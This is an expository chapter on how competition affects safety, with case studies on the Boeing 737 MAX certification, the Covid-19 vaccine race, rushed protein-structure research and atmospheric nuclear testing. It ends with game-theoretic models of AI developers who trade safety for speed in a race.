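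In a Boeing survey that year, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure". At least four representatives knew about the simulator test in which the pilot took more than ten seconds. The rules did not require them to tell the FAA, and the committee found no evidence that any of them did.

Delegation on this scale extended beyond the MAX. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft. The FAA's poor understanding of MCAS is therefore stronger evidence of what went wrong with the MAX than the number of tasks it delegated.

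### Two crashes and a $19 billion loss

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots fought to keep control. On 10 March 2019, another faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had grounded it.

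By January 2020 the crisis had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, far more than it could have owed Southwest. Yet the prospect of such a loss may not have been enough to prevent the crisis, as a rough calculation suggests. Suppose that accepting simulator training would have cost $400 million and prevented a $19 billion disaster. A manager thinking only of profit would still avoid the training if the chance of disaster seemed below about 2 percent.

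The calculation also depends on managers knowing what could go wrong. The MAX's chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing some of its key features. Airlines had a strong interest in safe aircraft, but they could not press Boeing about software they had never heard of. Rose had noted that market incentives have this weakness, since a firm may spend too little on safety when it knows more about the risks than its customers, employees and insurers do.

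Boeing later redesigned MCAS to use both sensors and recommended simulator training for MAX pilots. Despite the losses, its safety problems continued, and in January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft. Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight* reports that a Delaware court dismissed a suit seeking to hold Boeing's directors and officers responsible for the problems behind that accident. Wicho's *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* (2025) reports that a judge dropped the criminal case over the MAX crashes without a trial at the government's request, although he disagreed with the decision.

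### Did competition defeat the rules?

Competition gave Boeing a motive to hurry and to play down MCAS. Boeing also failed to meet the FAA-approved standard in at least one respect. The certified design included an alert to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but the alert did not work on more than 80 percent of MAX aircraft. Boeing discovered this in 2017 and kept delivering aircraft with the fault. By September 2020, the FAA had still not penalised the company for it.

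But with MCAS, the larger failure was in the rules and how the FAA applied them. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, which gave too little guidance on adding new technology to an old aircraft. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and the Boeing staff who acted for the agency were not independent enough. Rivalry with Airbus cannot explain the disaster by itself, because the two companies were also competing during the two decades in which the US airline death rate per passenger fell by 95 percent.

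The weak rules were connected to competition, though. Companies that all have to meet the same standard may still share an interest in making it easier to meet, and manufacturers had pressed for more delegation. After Congress ordered a review of certification in 2012, an FAA official and a Boeing employee co-chaired the committee that carried it out, and the FAA expanded delegation partly on the committee's advice. Unions representing the agency's engineers and inspectors warned that it already had too few staff to supervise the delegated work.

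The rules also favoured the quicker option. Since 1982, newly designed airliners had commonly carried a central system for displaying and ranking faults. The FAA let Boeing leave it off the MAX after the company argued that adding it to the old design would be impractical and expensive. The committee thought such a system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations remain open, including one to update the rule for changes to existing aircraft and the exceptions it allows.

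## Two scientific races: Covid-19 vaccines and protein structures

Boeing could not sell the MAX in the United States until the FAA had certified it. Vaccine makers similarly need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which first reviews the results of trials on human volunteers. Requiring approval before release avoids two problems with the remedies described earlier. The regulator does not have to put a price on the harm, as it would to set a tax. It also acts before the harm happens, so it matters less whether the maker could afford to pay compensation. Approval also leads rivals to compete to be the first to pass, because a company gains nothing by finishing first with a product that fails the review.

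The drawback of trials is that people whom a product would have saved may die waiting for it. Delay was unusually harmful in 2020, when drug companies raced to make a vaccine against Covid-19. Biologists who work out the shapes of proteins also race each other, but they can publish a rough result and still get the credit for being first.

### Eleven months from genome to vaccine

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, and companies began designing vaccines from it within days. Less than eleven months later, Britain became the first country to authorise a Covid-19 vaccine after a successful large trial. The previous record, for a mumps vaccine in the 1960s, was about four years.

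| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 January | Scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence |
| 11 August | Russia approves a vaccine before any large trial |
| 8 September | Nine companies promise to wait for large trials |
| 6 October | The FDA publishes its request for two months of follow-up |
| 9 November | Pfizer and BioNTech report that their vaccine works |
| 20 November | Pfizer and BioNTech apply to the FDA |
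| 2 December | Britain authorises their vaccine |
| 8 December | Britain gives the first dose outside a trial |
| 11 December | The FDA authorises the same vaccine |

By December the World Health Organization listed about 50 vaccine candidates in human trials and more than 150 at earlier stages. Even with this many competitors, a company could finish second and still do very well, because governments were ordering from several developers. In July the US government agreed to pay Pfizer and its partner BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the FDA authorised the vaccine. It also made deals with five other developers or partnerships, and other governments placed their own orders. The FDA authorised Moderna's vaccine a week after Pfizer's, and both companies went on to sell hundreds of millions of doses.

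Extra competitors were probably less wasteful in the vaccine race than in Mankiw and Whinston's examples. While vaccines were scarce, a second successful one mostly added doses that nobody else could supply, so little of its maker's gain came at rivals' expense. Having many candidates also made it more likely that at least one would work. Merck, one of the world's largest vaccine makers, gave up on both of its candidates in January 2021.

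Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated how many deaths the vaccines prevented between 8 December 2020 and 8 December 2021. They fitted a model of the virus's spread to death records from 185 countries and territories, excluding China, then reran it without vaccines. Using officially reported Covid-19 deaths, the estimate was 14.4 million. Many countries missed a large share of their Covid-19 deaths, so the researchers also used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year. That raised the estimate to 19.8 million, or 63 percent of the deaths that would have occurred without vaccines.

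Watson and colleagues assumed in their model that people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines. New lockdowns might have prevented some of those deaths, but they would have done harm too. The researchers also estimated the effect of having vaccines at all, not the effect of competition between vaccine makers. Even so, their higher estimate averages about 54,000 lives saved a day, so a delay of a few weeks would probably have led to hundreds of thousands more deaths.

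Poor countries gained much less. By the higher estimate, vaccines prevented about 180,000 deaths in low-income countries and 8 million in high-income ones. Watson and colleagues attribute the shortage of doses in poorer countries partly to some countries obtaining more than their share of the supply. The advance orders encouraged companies to make vaccines quickly, but they also let richer buyers get doses first.

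### The promise to wait for trial results

By September 2020 much of the pressure to hurry came from politicians. President Donald Trump had repeatedly said that vaccines would be ready before the election on 3 November. Russia had already approved one, and BGR reported that China had cleared three for emergency use in some groups while large trials were still running.

The FDA did not rule out applications before the end of Phase 3, the large final trial that tests whether a vaccine works. Its head, Stephen Hahn, said companies could decide when to apply. If one applied before Phase 3 ended, "we may find that appropriate", he said in remarks that the Star-Telegram (2020) reprinted.

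On 8 September the heads of nine rival companies published a joint pledge, printed in full in Pfizer's *Biopharma Leaders Unite To Stand With Science* (2020). They promised to apply for authorisation only after showing that their vaccine was safe and effective in a Phase 3 trial that met the requirements of regulators such as the FDA. Insurance Journal's *9 Coronavirus Vaccine Developers Pledge to Uphold Scientific Safety Standards* (2020) called this an unusual promise to follow "well-established rules".

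The companies said they hoped to protect public confidence, and they had a shared interest in doing so. If one had rushed out a vaccine that harmed people, the public might have refused the others' vaccines too.

The pledge was weak as a contract, though. It did not specify how long companies should watch volunteers for side effects, and it included no inspections or penalties. It also left the standard to the regulators, so if the FDA had lowered its requirements, the companies could have applied sooner without breaking the pledge.

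### Would the FDA have refused early applications anyway?

While the companies were making their promise, FDA scientists were drafting stricter advice. They wanted at least half of a trial's volunteers to be two months or more past their last dose. According to GBH's *FDA releases long awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance* (2020), they also wanted to see at least five severe cases of Covid-19 in the placebo group, to help show whether a vaccine prevented serious illness. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, noted that the two-month rule made authorisation before the election unlikely.

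White House officials tried to stop the FDA from requiring two months of follow-up. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, which had a Democratic majority, described the dispute in a 2022 report based on internal emails and an interview with Hahn. The FDA sent its draft to the White House in September, and officials including the chief of staff, Mark Meadows, objected to the requirement. On 6 October, after weeks without an answer, the FDA published it in an appendix to briefing papers for a meeting of its advisers. The agency told the White House but did not ask for permission. Later that day Meadows called Hahn to say that the White House had approved the formal guidance. Local 10's *Panel details pressure campaign for unproven COVID treatment* (2022) puts the delay at more than three weeks.

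Roll Call's *FDA releases high coronavirus vaccine standards despite White House resistance* (2020) pointed out that the guidance was not legally binding. But the FDA would also decide on the applications, so a company that ignored the advice could expect a refusal. The companies took the guidance into account. Pfizer had intended to first look at its results after 32 volunteers fell ill with Covid-19, but it dropped that step after talking to the FDA. Its first analysis, in November, covered 94 cases. It then waited 11 days for the two months of safety data before applying.

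The pledge therefore never faced a real test. Until 6 October, none of the nine companies had Phase 3 results to submit early. After that date, an early application would have had little chance of success. In terms of the two-developer game, the FDA had removed the reward for going fast, so waiting was each company's best choice with or without the pledge.

The pledge could still have mattered in the four weeks before the FDA published its advice. The FDA can authorise a vaccine only if the maker applies, so the companies' joint refusal to apply early gave politicians less reason to press the agency. But White House officials kept objecting for weeks after the pledge, which suggests it did little to discourage them. If they had won, the promise to wait for Phase 3 results would have become the main restraint on the companies. Because the FDA did publish its advice, the episode offers little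 evidence that rivals will keep such a promise without a regulator behind it. The same problem arises with AI companies' safety pledges.

### Why important proteins attract rushed work

Vaccine designers also needed to know the shape of the spike protein, which the coronavirus uses to enter human cells. The scientists who first worked out this shape published one of the most cited papers of the pandemic. Such rewards make structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, a highly competitive field.

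Most structural biologists have used X-ray crystallography. They grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and record the pattern the rays make. They then build a model of the protein's atoms and adjust it until it fits the pattern. Better crystals and more careful adjustment give a more accurate model, but both take time, during which another team may publish first.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, set out how a scientist might choose when to stop. Suppose a project has potential P, meaning how important a perfect result would be. Its quality Q(m) rises with m, the time the scientist spends on it, but each extra month adds less than the one before. Let π be the chance of finishing first, F the winner's share of the credit and S the runner-up's smaller share. The scientist chooses m to maximise

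e^(−rm) · P · Q(m) · [πF + (1 − π)S]

where r is the rate at which a reward loses value as it moves further into the future. Because P multiplies the whole expression, a project's importance does not by itself change the best time to stop. But important projects attract more rivals. Each extra month then brings a greater risk of losing first place, so the scientist publishes sooner and the work is rougher. The model predicts that the most important projects will be the worst executed.

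### Measuring speed and quality

Testing this prediction requires a measure of quality that does not depend on how interesting the result is. Structural biology has one because its journals and funders generally require scientists to deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971. Hill and Stein studied 20,434 structures from the archive, each the first released for its protein or a close relative.

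They estimated each project's potential by predicting how highly its paper would rank in citations over its first three years. They based the prediction on what a scientist could have known in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The measure is rough, explaining only about 18 percent of the variation in actual ranks.

For quality, they combined three scores:

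- Resolution is the finest detail visible in the X-ray data. It is measured in ångströms, or ten-billionths of a metre, and a smaller number is better.
- R-free shows how badly the model fits a portion of the data, about a tenth, that the scientist set aside while building it.
- The third score is the share of the protein's building blocks that sit at implausible angles, which usually points to a mistake.

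The archive calculates or checks all three scores itself, so scientists cannot inflate them.

Hill and Stein then compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. The high-potential projects had about a 10 percent chance of being in a race that two teams had nearly finished, compared with 6 percent for the others. Scientists completed the high-potential projects about two and a half months sooner after collecting their X-ray data, but the quality of these projects was 0.7 standard deviations lower, a large gap.

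### Teams with less reason to race

Important proteins might be harder to work on, which could explain the gap in quality. When Hill and Stein adjusted for protein size, which strongly affects quality, the gap shrank by only about a tenth, but size does not capture everything that makes a protein difficult.

Structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that mapped a wide range of proteins for others to use, provided a better test. They published papers on only 19 percent of their structures in the sample, compared with 83 percent for other scientists, so they had less reason to worry about being first. If difficulty alone explained why quality fell as potential rose, it should have fallen just as steeply for these groups as for other scientists, but it fell less than half as steeply. From this difference, Hill and Stein estimated that competition lowered the quality of high-potential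 structures by 0.4 standard deviations and sped up work on them by more than four months.

The true effect on quality could be larger, because the structural-genomics groups may have felt some competition too. Although competition made other scientists hurry their important projects, the structural-genomics groups still took over a year less on average to release their structures, mainly because they often did not write a paper.

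Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly varied how likely it was that another team was doing the same work. Those who thought a rival was unlikely expected to finish in 17 months, compared with 11 months for those who thought one was very likely. The second group planned only slightly fewer quality checks, scoring 3.4 percent lower on an index of six. The archive's scores show a more serious loss of quality than these answers suggest, perhaps because scientists do not like to admit to cutting corners.

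Researchers in other fields gave broadly similar answers. But only about 8 percent of the nearly 100,000 people contacted for that wider survey completed it, so those who did may not be typical.

### Who pays for poor structures

The team that publishes first keeps most of the credit even if its structure is rough, and much of the extra work this causes falls on other people. Hill and Stein describe a team that could produce a 2.5-ångström structure in a year but rushes out a 3.0-ångström one in six months. Anyone who needs the better version usually has to grow a new crystal and start almost from scratch, which takes another year. Together, the two teams spend 18 months on a structure the first could have produced in 12.

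Later teams repair most of the damage, recovering about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing. This costs them and their funders roughly $120,000 per structure. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. The higher figure includes every repeated structure, even when the new version was no better. The lower figure includes only clear improvements and is more believable, though better equipment would have led to some of those repeats without any race.

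Neither figure includes the harm caused by delays. When someone does improve a structure, the better version appears about three years later on average. A rough structure may be good enough to show what a protein does, but designing a drug to fit it generally takes a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or better. About 35 percent of the structures from ordinary laboratories in the sample did not meet that standard. Some patients may wait longer for treatments because scientists were competing for credit.

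Structural biologists once limited the race informally. When a team announced that it had crystallised a protein, others usually let that team finish the work without competition. Like the halibut quotas, this norm settled who would get the prize before the final rush began. It broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer. Some journals have since tried to reduce the disadvantage of coming second by promising to treat a paper the same way even if a rival has just published a similar result.

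### How the checks on quality differed

Speed was valuable in both races. A vaccine that arrived months later would have saved fewer lives, and the spike protein's structure was most useful while companies were still designing vaccines. But a company with poor trial results could not expect to sell its vaccine in the United States, while a laboratory with a rough structure could publish it anyway and get the credit.

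Protein structures did go through some checks. Journals review papers before publishing them, and since 2013 the Protein Data Bank has required an automatic quality report on each new X-ray structure. The reports describe a structure's quality but do not set a minimum standard. A strict minimum would remove the reward for publishing a rushed result, but it would also hold back rough structures that other scientists could already use. The case for a strict minimum is stronger for vaccines, because doctors give them to millions of healthy people and cannot take back a dose.

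Even for vaccines, the approval process did not prevent every rushed mistake. AstraZeneca gave some of its trial volunteers half doses, an error that Hill and Stein attribute to extreme time pressure. Scientists said the error made them less confident in the results, and correcting it would have required starting again with new volunteers. British regulators authorised the vaccine anyway in December 2020, but the FDA never did.

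The two races differed in too many other ways for a comparison to show how much of the vaccines' quality came from the approval process. Governments helped pay for several of the vaccines and promised to buy doses before anyone knew which would work. The companies were under intense public scrutiny, whereas structural biologists often keep their projects secret. The vaccine makers also had reputations to protect. Fear of lawsuits probably played little part, because US law shielded them from most claims over side effects.

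## Nuclear weapons tests and the 1963 treaty that moved them underground

Unlike vaccine makers, whose regulators could refuse to approve their products, the United States and the Soviet Union answered to no higher authority when they raced to build better nuclear weapons after the Second World War. They tested new designs by exploding them, usually in the open air, and the wind carried the radioactive debris, or fallout, over countries that had no part in the race. In 1963 the two rivals and Britain agreed to stop testing in the open air, but they kept testing underground and building weapons.

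### Where the fallout went

Eight countries have carried out 2,056 nuclear tests since 1945, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. About a quarter were in the atmosphere.

| Country | Atmospheric tests | Underground tests | Last atmospheric test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 815 | 1962 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 496 | 1962 |
| Britain | 21 | 24 | 1958 |
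| France | 50 | 160 | 1974 |
| China | 23 | 22 | 1980 |
| India, Pakistan and North Korea | 0 | 11 | – |

The atmospheric tests released as much energy as 440 million tons (440 megatons) of TNT, or roughly 30,000 Hiroshima bombs.

The heaviest fallout fell near the test sites, most of which were on indigenous peoples' land. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands exploded with more than twice the expected force. Its fallout spread over 11,000 square kilometres, reached inhabited islands and sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. *The Legacy of U.S. Nuclear Testing in the Marshall Islands* (Makhijani, 2025) reports that even in the atolls that officials classed as "low exposure", people's thyroid glands received an average dose 60 percent higher than among evacuees from Pripyat, the town beside Chernobyl. US government scientists estimate between 170 and 500 extra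 cancers among the Marshallese. The same rate in the American population of the 1950s would have meant 2 million to 6 million cases.

Americans were exposed to fallout too. The government had shelved a plan for a test site in the United States, but it chose a site in Nevada after the first Soviet test in 1949 and the outbreak of the Korean War. High winds carried debris across the continent until rain brought it down on pastures. Cows ate the grass, and families drank milk containing radioactive iodine.

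Milk also carried strontium-90, which the body stores in bones and teeth because it resembles calcium. Scientists and volunteers in St. Louis collected baby teeth and measured the strontium-90 in them. Strontium-90 has no natural source, so they could be confident it came from nuclear explosions. Their first results, in 1961, showed that levels had risen steadily in children born during the 1950s. The teeth proved that fallout was getting into children far from any test site, though not that it had made them ill.

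### Estimating the deaths

Doctors can rarely tell which cancers fallout caused, because cancer is common and most people received only a small extra dose. One way to estimate the toll is to multiply the total dose by the risk per unit of dose. In 1958 the Soviet weapons designer Andrei Sakharov did this for carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that nuclear explosions create from nitrogen in the air. It takes 5,700 years to lose half its radioactivity. von Hippel (2022), in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, repeated the calculation with newer figures:

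1. A United Nations scientific committee estimated the carbon-14 dose to everyone, now and in the future, at 26 million person-sieverts. (A sievert measures a radiation dose by the harm it can do, and person-sieverts add up the doses of many people.)
2. The US National Academies put the risk of cancer at 5 to 20 percent per sievert.
3. Multiplying the two gives 1.3 million to 5.2 million serious illnesses over thousands of years.

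Other fallout adds about 4 million person-sieverts, most of which people have already received. If half the cancers are fatal, the full dose of 30 million person-sieverts implies 750,000 to 3 million deaths. *Is it Safe?* (Casey-Maslen, Østern et al., 2025), a study for the charity Norwegian People's Aid, projects at least two million deaths from cancer and a similar number from cardiovascular disease. It says a quarter of the cancer deaths have already happened.

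These totals depend on the assumption that even a tiny dose carries a proportionate risk, on the size of future populations, and on how well future doctors treat cancer. About 90 percent of the carbon-14 dose will arrive after 2050.

Another method is to look for extra deaths in places that received more fallout. Meyers (2021), in *Some Unintended Fallout from Defense Policy*, compared changes in death rates across American counties after the Nevada tests of 1951 to 1958. Where the fallout landed depended partly on where it happened to rain, which makes the comparison more convincing. He found hundreds of thousands of premature deaths. An early version, Meyers (2017), gave 330,000 to 441,000 deaths by 1973, and Quartz's *US nuclear tests killed far more civilians than we knew* (2017) later reported 340,000 to 690,000.

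Estimates based on radiation doses are far lower. A federal study reviewed by the National Academies (2003) attributed about 11,000 American deaths to all countries' tests. IEER, a research institute, added the effects of radioactive material inside the body and estimated about 17,000. The estimates differ partly because Meyers counted deaths from every cause and found a larger increase than cancer alone could explain. Low doses may do harm that the standard calculations miss, or something else may have raised death rates in the same counties. His estimates also changed substantially between versions, so the size of the American toll remains very uncertain.

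### How little of the harm fell on the testers

By von Hippel's figures, each megaton exploded in the atmosphere leads to roughly 3,000 to 12,000 serious illnesses through carbon-14. Carbon-14 spreads around the world, so Americans, about 6 percent of the world's population in 1963, receive only a small part of the dose. A president who considered only the harm to Americans before 2050 would have counted about 20 to 70 illnesses from a one-megaton test. That estimate leaves out local fallout, but it shows that each superpower had reason to consider only a small share of the long-term damage.

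The victims have had little success making governments pay. France tested its first bombs in Algeria, but Casey-Maslen and colleagues report that only 2 of the 1,026 successful claims under its compensation scheme came from Algerians. No nuclear-armed state has formally apologised for its tests.

### Why neither superpower wanted to stop first

Each government feared that if it stopped testing, the other would develop better weapons. Edward Teller, the leading American advocate of hydrogen bombs, argued that a ban would let the Soviet Union pull ahead. He also told President Dwight Eisenhower that more tests would produce "virtually clean" bombs with almost no fallout. The Soviet physicist O. I. Leipunskii pointed out that even these bombs would produce carbon-14.

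Both governments also heard from insiders that some tests were unnecessary. Sakharov said so to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to such people. In Washington, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara privately thought new atmospheric tests were "not really necessary". But another official warned President John F. Kennedy that the Soviet Union might gain a significant advantage if it carried out two series of tests without an American response. Kennedy disliked the idea of reopening the race but approved the tests.

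By then the superpowers had already tried to stop testing together. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, offered to halt if the other nuclear powers did. Eisenhower dismissed the offer as a "gimmick", since the United States was about to begin its own series. In August he proposed a one-year pause, to begin on 31 October, when negotiations would open. Both countries rushed to test before the deadline. The United States carried out at least 54 tests in September and October, and the Soviet Union carried out 14.

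No country tested in 1959. The moratorium had no inspections or penalties, yet the Americans, Soviets and British observed it for almost three years. Their restraint suggests that the contest was for a while closer to a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, because each side was willing to hold back as long as the other did. But talks on a permanent ban stalled after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane in May 1960. In August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced it would resume testing, citing the international situation and the tests France had begun the year before.

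American scientists led by Hans Bethe concluded that Soviet laboratories had probably worked at full capacity throughout the moratorium. American laboratories had done much less. Other countries could detect a large explosion but not the preparations for one, so the side that planned to break the moratorium gained a head start. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the Soviet Union began testing again, and atmospheric tests in April 1962. In 1961 and 1962 the two countries set off explosions totalling 264 megatons, including a 50-megaton Soviet bomb, the largest ever. Those two years account for about 60 percent of the explosive power of all atmospheric tests.

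### Why they could agree on a partial ban

Public opposition had been growing since the Marshall Islands accident. American support for a test ban rose from 20 percent in 1954 to 63 percent in 1957, and more than 9,000 scientists signed a petition organised by the chemist Linus Pauling. Kennedy's science adviser later said public campaigning was one of the main reasons the president pursued a treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which brought the superpowers close to nuclear war, made both leaders more eager to reduce tensions.

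They still had to agree on how to detect cheating. In 1958 experts from both sides had proposed a network of about 170 monitoring posts, which they thought could detect most underground explosions of 5 kilotons or more (a kiloton is a thousandth of a megaton). New data soon led American officials to raise that threshold to 20 kilotons, more than the Hiroshima bomb. American researchers also calculated that a 300-kiloton explosion in a large enough cavity could look like a 1-kiloton one. Distinguishing a small test from an earthquake might require a visit to the site. The United States and Britain wanted 20 such visits a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. Khrushchev regarded any more as spying, and in April 1963 he withdrew even that offer.

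Atmospheric tests were easier to detect than underground ones because their fallout drifted across borders. It harmed people in other countries, but those countries could also collect it as evidence of a test. In July 1963 Khrushchev proposed banning tests everywhere except underground, as Sakharov had urged. This ban would not require either side to admit inspectors, and negotiators finished the treaty in ten days.

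Neither side had to give up much. American military chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the United States kept up a vigorous programme of underground tests. By 1962 the United States had carried out 89 of these and the Soviet Union two, so many Soviet weapons designers thought the treaty favoured the Americans. American opponents, by contrast, worried that it would preserve the Soviet lead in very large bombs. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 14.

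### Less fallout, but more warheads

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which took effect in October 1963, bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground tests as long as their radioactive debris stays within the testing country's borders, a condition that protects people in other countries but not the testing country's own citizens.

Radioactive debris in the atmosphere declined substantially after the treaty. France and China refused to join, and France kept testing in the air until 1974 and China until 1980. Chinese officials called the treaty a fraud, arguing that the three signatories had already learned what they needed from atmospheric tests and now wanted to keep others from catching up. French and Chinese tests added 31 megatons, about 7 percent of the total. The treaty could do much good without these two countries because fallout accumulates,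 and the countries that joined had produced most of it. A single holdout would matter far more if it could cause the whole harm by itself.

The treaty probably prevented a great deal of illness. At the 1961–62 rate of 132 megatons a year, carbon-14 from each further year of testing would have caused some 400,000 to 1.6 million serious illnesses. But Arthur Dean, one of the American negotiators, believed that public opposition would have forced the United States to stop atmospheric tests within four years even without the treaty.

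Underground tests still produced some fallout. A fully contained test releases very little, but the United Nations notes that a test can release a considerable amount if it vents to the surface. A Soviet explosion in 1965 sent about a fifth of its debris into the air, and some reached Japan. The United States complained, but the treaty provided no penalties.

Meanwhile the arms race continued. The United States carried out 385 weapons tests from 1963 to 1972, up from 268 in the previous ten years. The Soviet total fell from 218 to 157 because Soviet testers could not match the American pace underground. In 1963 the United States had about 28,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 in 1967, while the Soviet stockpile grew until 1986, when it reached roughly 40,000.

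In the two-developer game, the treaty would be like a filter that removes most of the damage to outsiders but leaves each developer's reasons to go fast in place. Such an agreement can be worth having, and it is easier to reach because nobody has to stop competing. The White House accord on AI of September 2026 also does not limit speed. But the nuclear race also exposed outsiders to the risk of a war that could have killed people in countries allied with neither side. The treaty did not limit the size of arsenals, and strategists disagree about whether larger ones made such a war more likely or helped deter it.

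A 1996 treaty bans all nuclear explosions, including those underground. Monitors can now detect underground tests down to about 1 kiloton with high confidence, yet the treaty is not in force. The United States and China have never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, North Korea is the only country known to have tested since 1998. But *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. President Donald Trump accused Russia and China of already testing, which both deny.

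## Models of AI developers who compete on speed and share the risk

Scientists could measure the fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests as it built up over the years, but losing control of a very powerful AI system, the accident that most worries many AI researchers, would provide no such series of measurements. Researchers have therefore used mathematical models to study how competition might affect the danger. The models can show which features of a race lead developers to take more risk, though their results differ on some points, including the effect of an extra competitor. They cannot be used to estimate how likely a disaster is, because their numbers are mostly assumptions.

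### Capability, safety and enmity

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Their model has five parts:

- Capability, c, is a team's ability to build AI. It is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- Safety, s, is the care a team chooses to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
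- The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first and wins.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels have no effect.
- A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI is safe. The number e is "enmity", or how much the team minds a rival's victory. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

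The size of µ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 10, a team that drops every precaution adds only 1 to its score, while the teams' abilities may differ by as much as 10. If µ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally able, and a small cut in safety can decide the race.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all have chosen the same safety level. One team considers lowering its safety by a small amount, ε:

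1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ.
2. Winning instead of a rival is worth s · e to the team, because either AI would be safe with probability s and the team prefers its own success by e. The expected gain is therefore ε · s · e/µ.
3. The team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous. This costs it ε/n.

At the Nash equilibrium, the gain equals the loss, so s = µ/(e · n). The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(e · n), or zero if µ is at least e · n.

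### Two teams cut corners

If two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 both choose complete safety, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. But a team whose rival is perfectly safe does best by lowering its own safety to about 0.82, which raises its chance of winning to 67 percent and its expected payoff to 0.54. The rival then does best by lowering its safety to 0.70, the first team responds by lowering its own to 0.62, and so on until both reach 0.5.

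The chance of disaster is then 50 percent, and each team's payoff has halved to 0.25. Each still has an even chance of winning, so cutting precautions has given neither an advantage, much like the fast engines in the ten-boat fishery. Both would gain from a common rule requiring complete safety. This conclusion assumes that the only benefit of finishing sooner is finishing first. If having AI earlier were valuable in itself, the teams might prefer some risk to a long wait, as the two developers did when speed was worth 5 to each.

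In this example, if enmity e falls to 0.5, both teams choose complete safety without any rule. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, or everyone's. With µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

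| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

When everyone's capability is public, the danger depends on how close the race is. If the leader has an advantage of Δ and chooses safety level s, the runner-up must lower its own safety to s − Δ to overtake it, for an expected payoff of s − Δ. If the runner-up lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. These payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can choose that safety level without tempting the runner-up to overtake it. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader who is ahead by 0.3 will choose a safety level of only 0.3 and cause a disaster 70 percent of the time.

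If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risk, because a strong team will probably win anyway and has less to gain by cutting corners. Teams that know no one's capability, including their own, are the safest, because they cannot respond to a close race or to their own weakness. Armstrong and colleagues thought this case fitted AI research in 2013, when teams knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. The other two cases can switch order, with public knowledge safer than private knowledge, when enmity and µ are both low.

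*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) found that players also responded to their position in the race. Paired players repeatedly chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The unsafe move earned a player more right away but raised that player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The researchers had expected players to be more careful when this risk could reach 90 percent than when it could reach only 60 percent, but found no difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. Players made unsafe moves more often when they had fallen behind or when their opponent had just made one.

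Those last patterns came from analyses the researchers had not planned, so they need to be replicated. The setback also fell only on the player who took the risk, so the study tested competitive pressure but not shared danger.

Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model, in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population, to interpret the results. Han and colleagues have used such models of AI races since 2020, but these often left out players who start unsafely and then copy their opponent. In one version of the new model, players who are always unsafe do best when the maximum risk is 10 percent, those who start unsafely and then copy do best at 60 percent, and those who start safely and then copy do best at 90 percent. Copying an opponent can therefore support either safe or unsafe behavior, depending partly on how players start.

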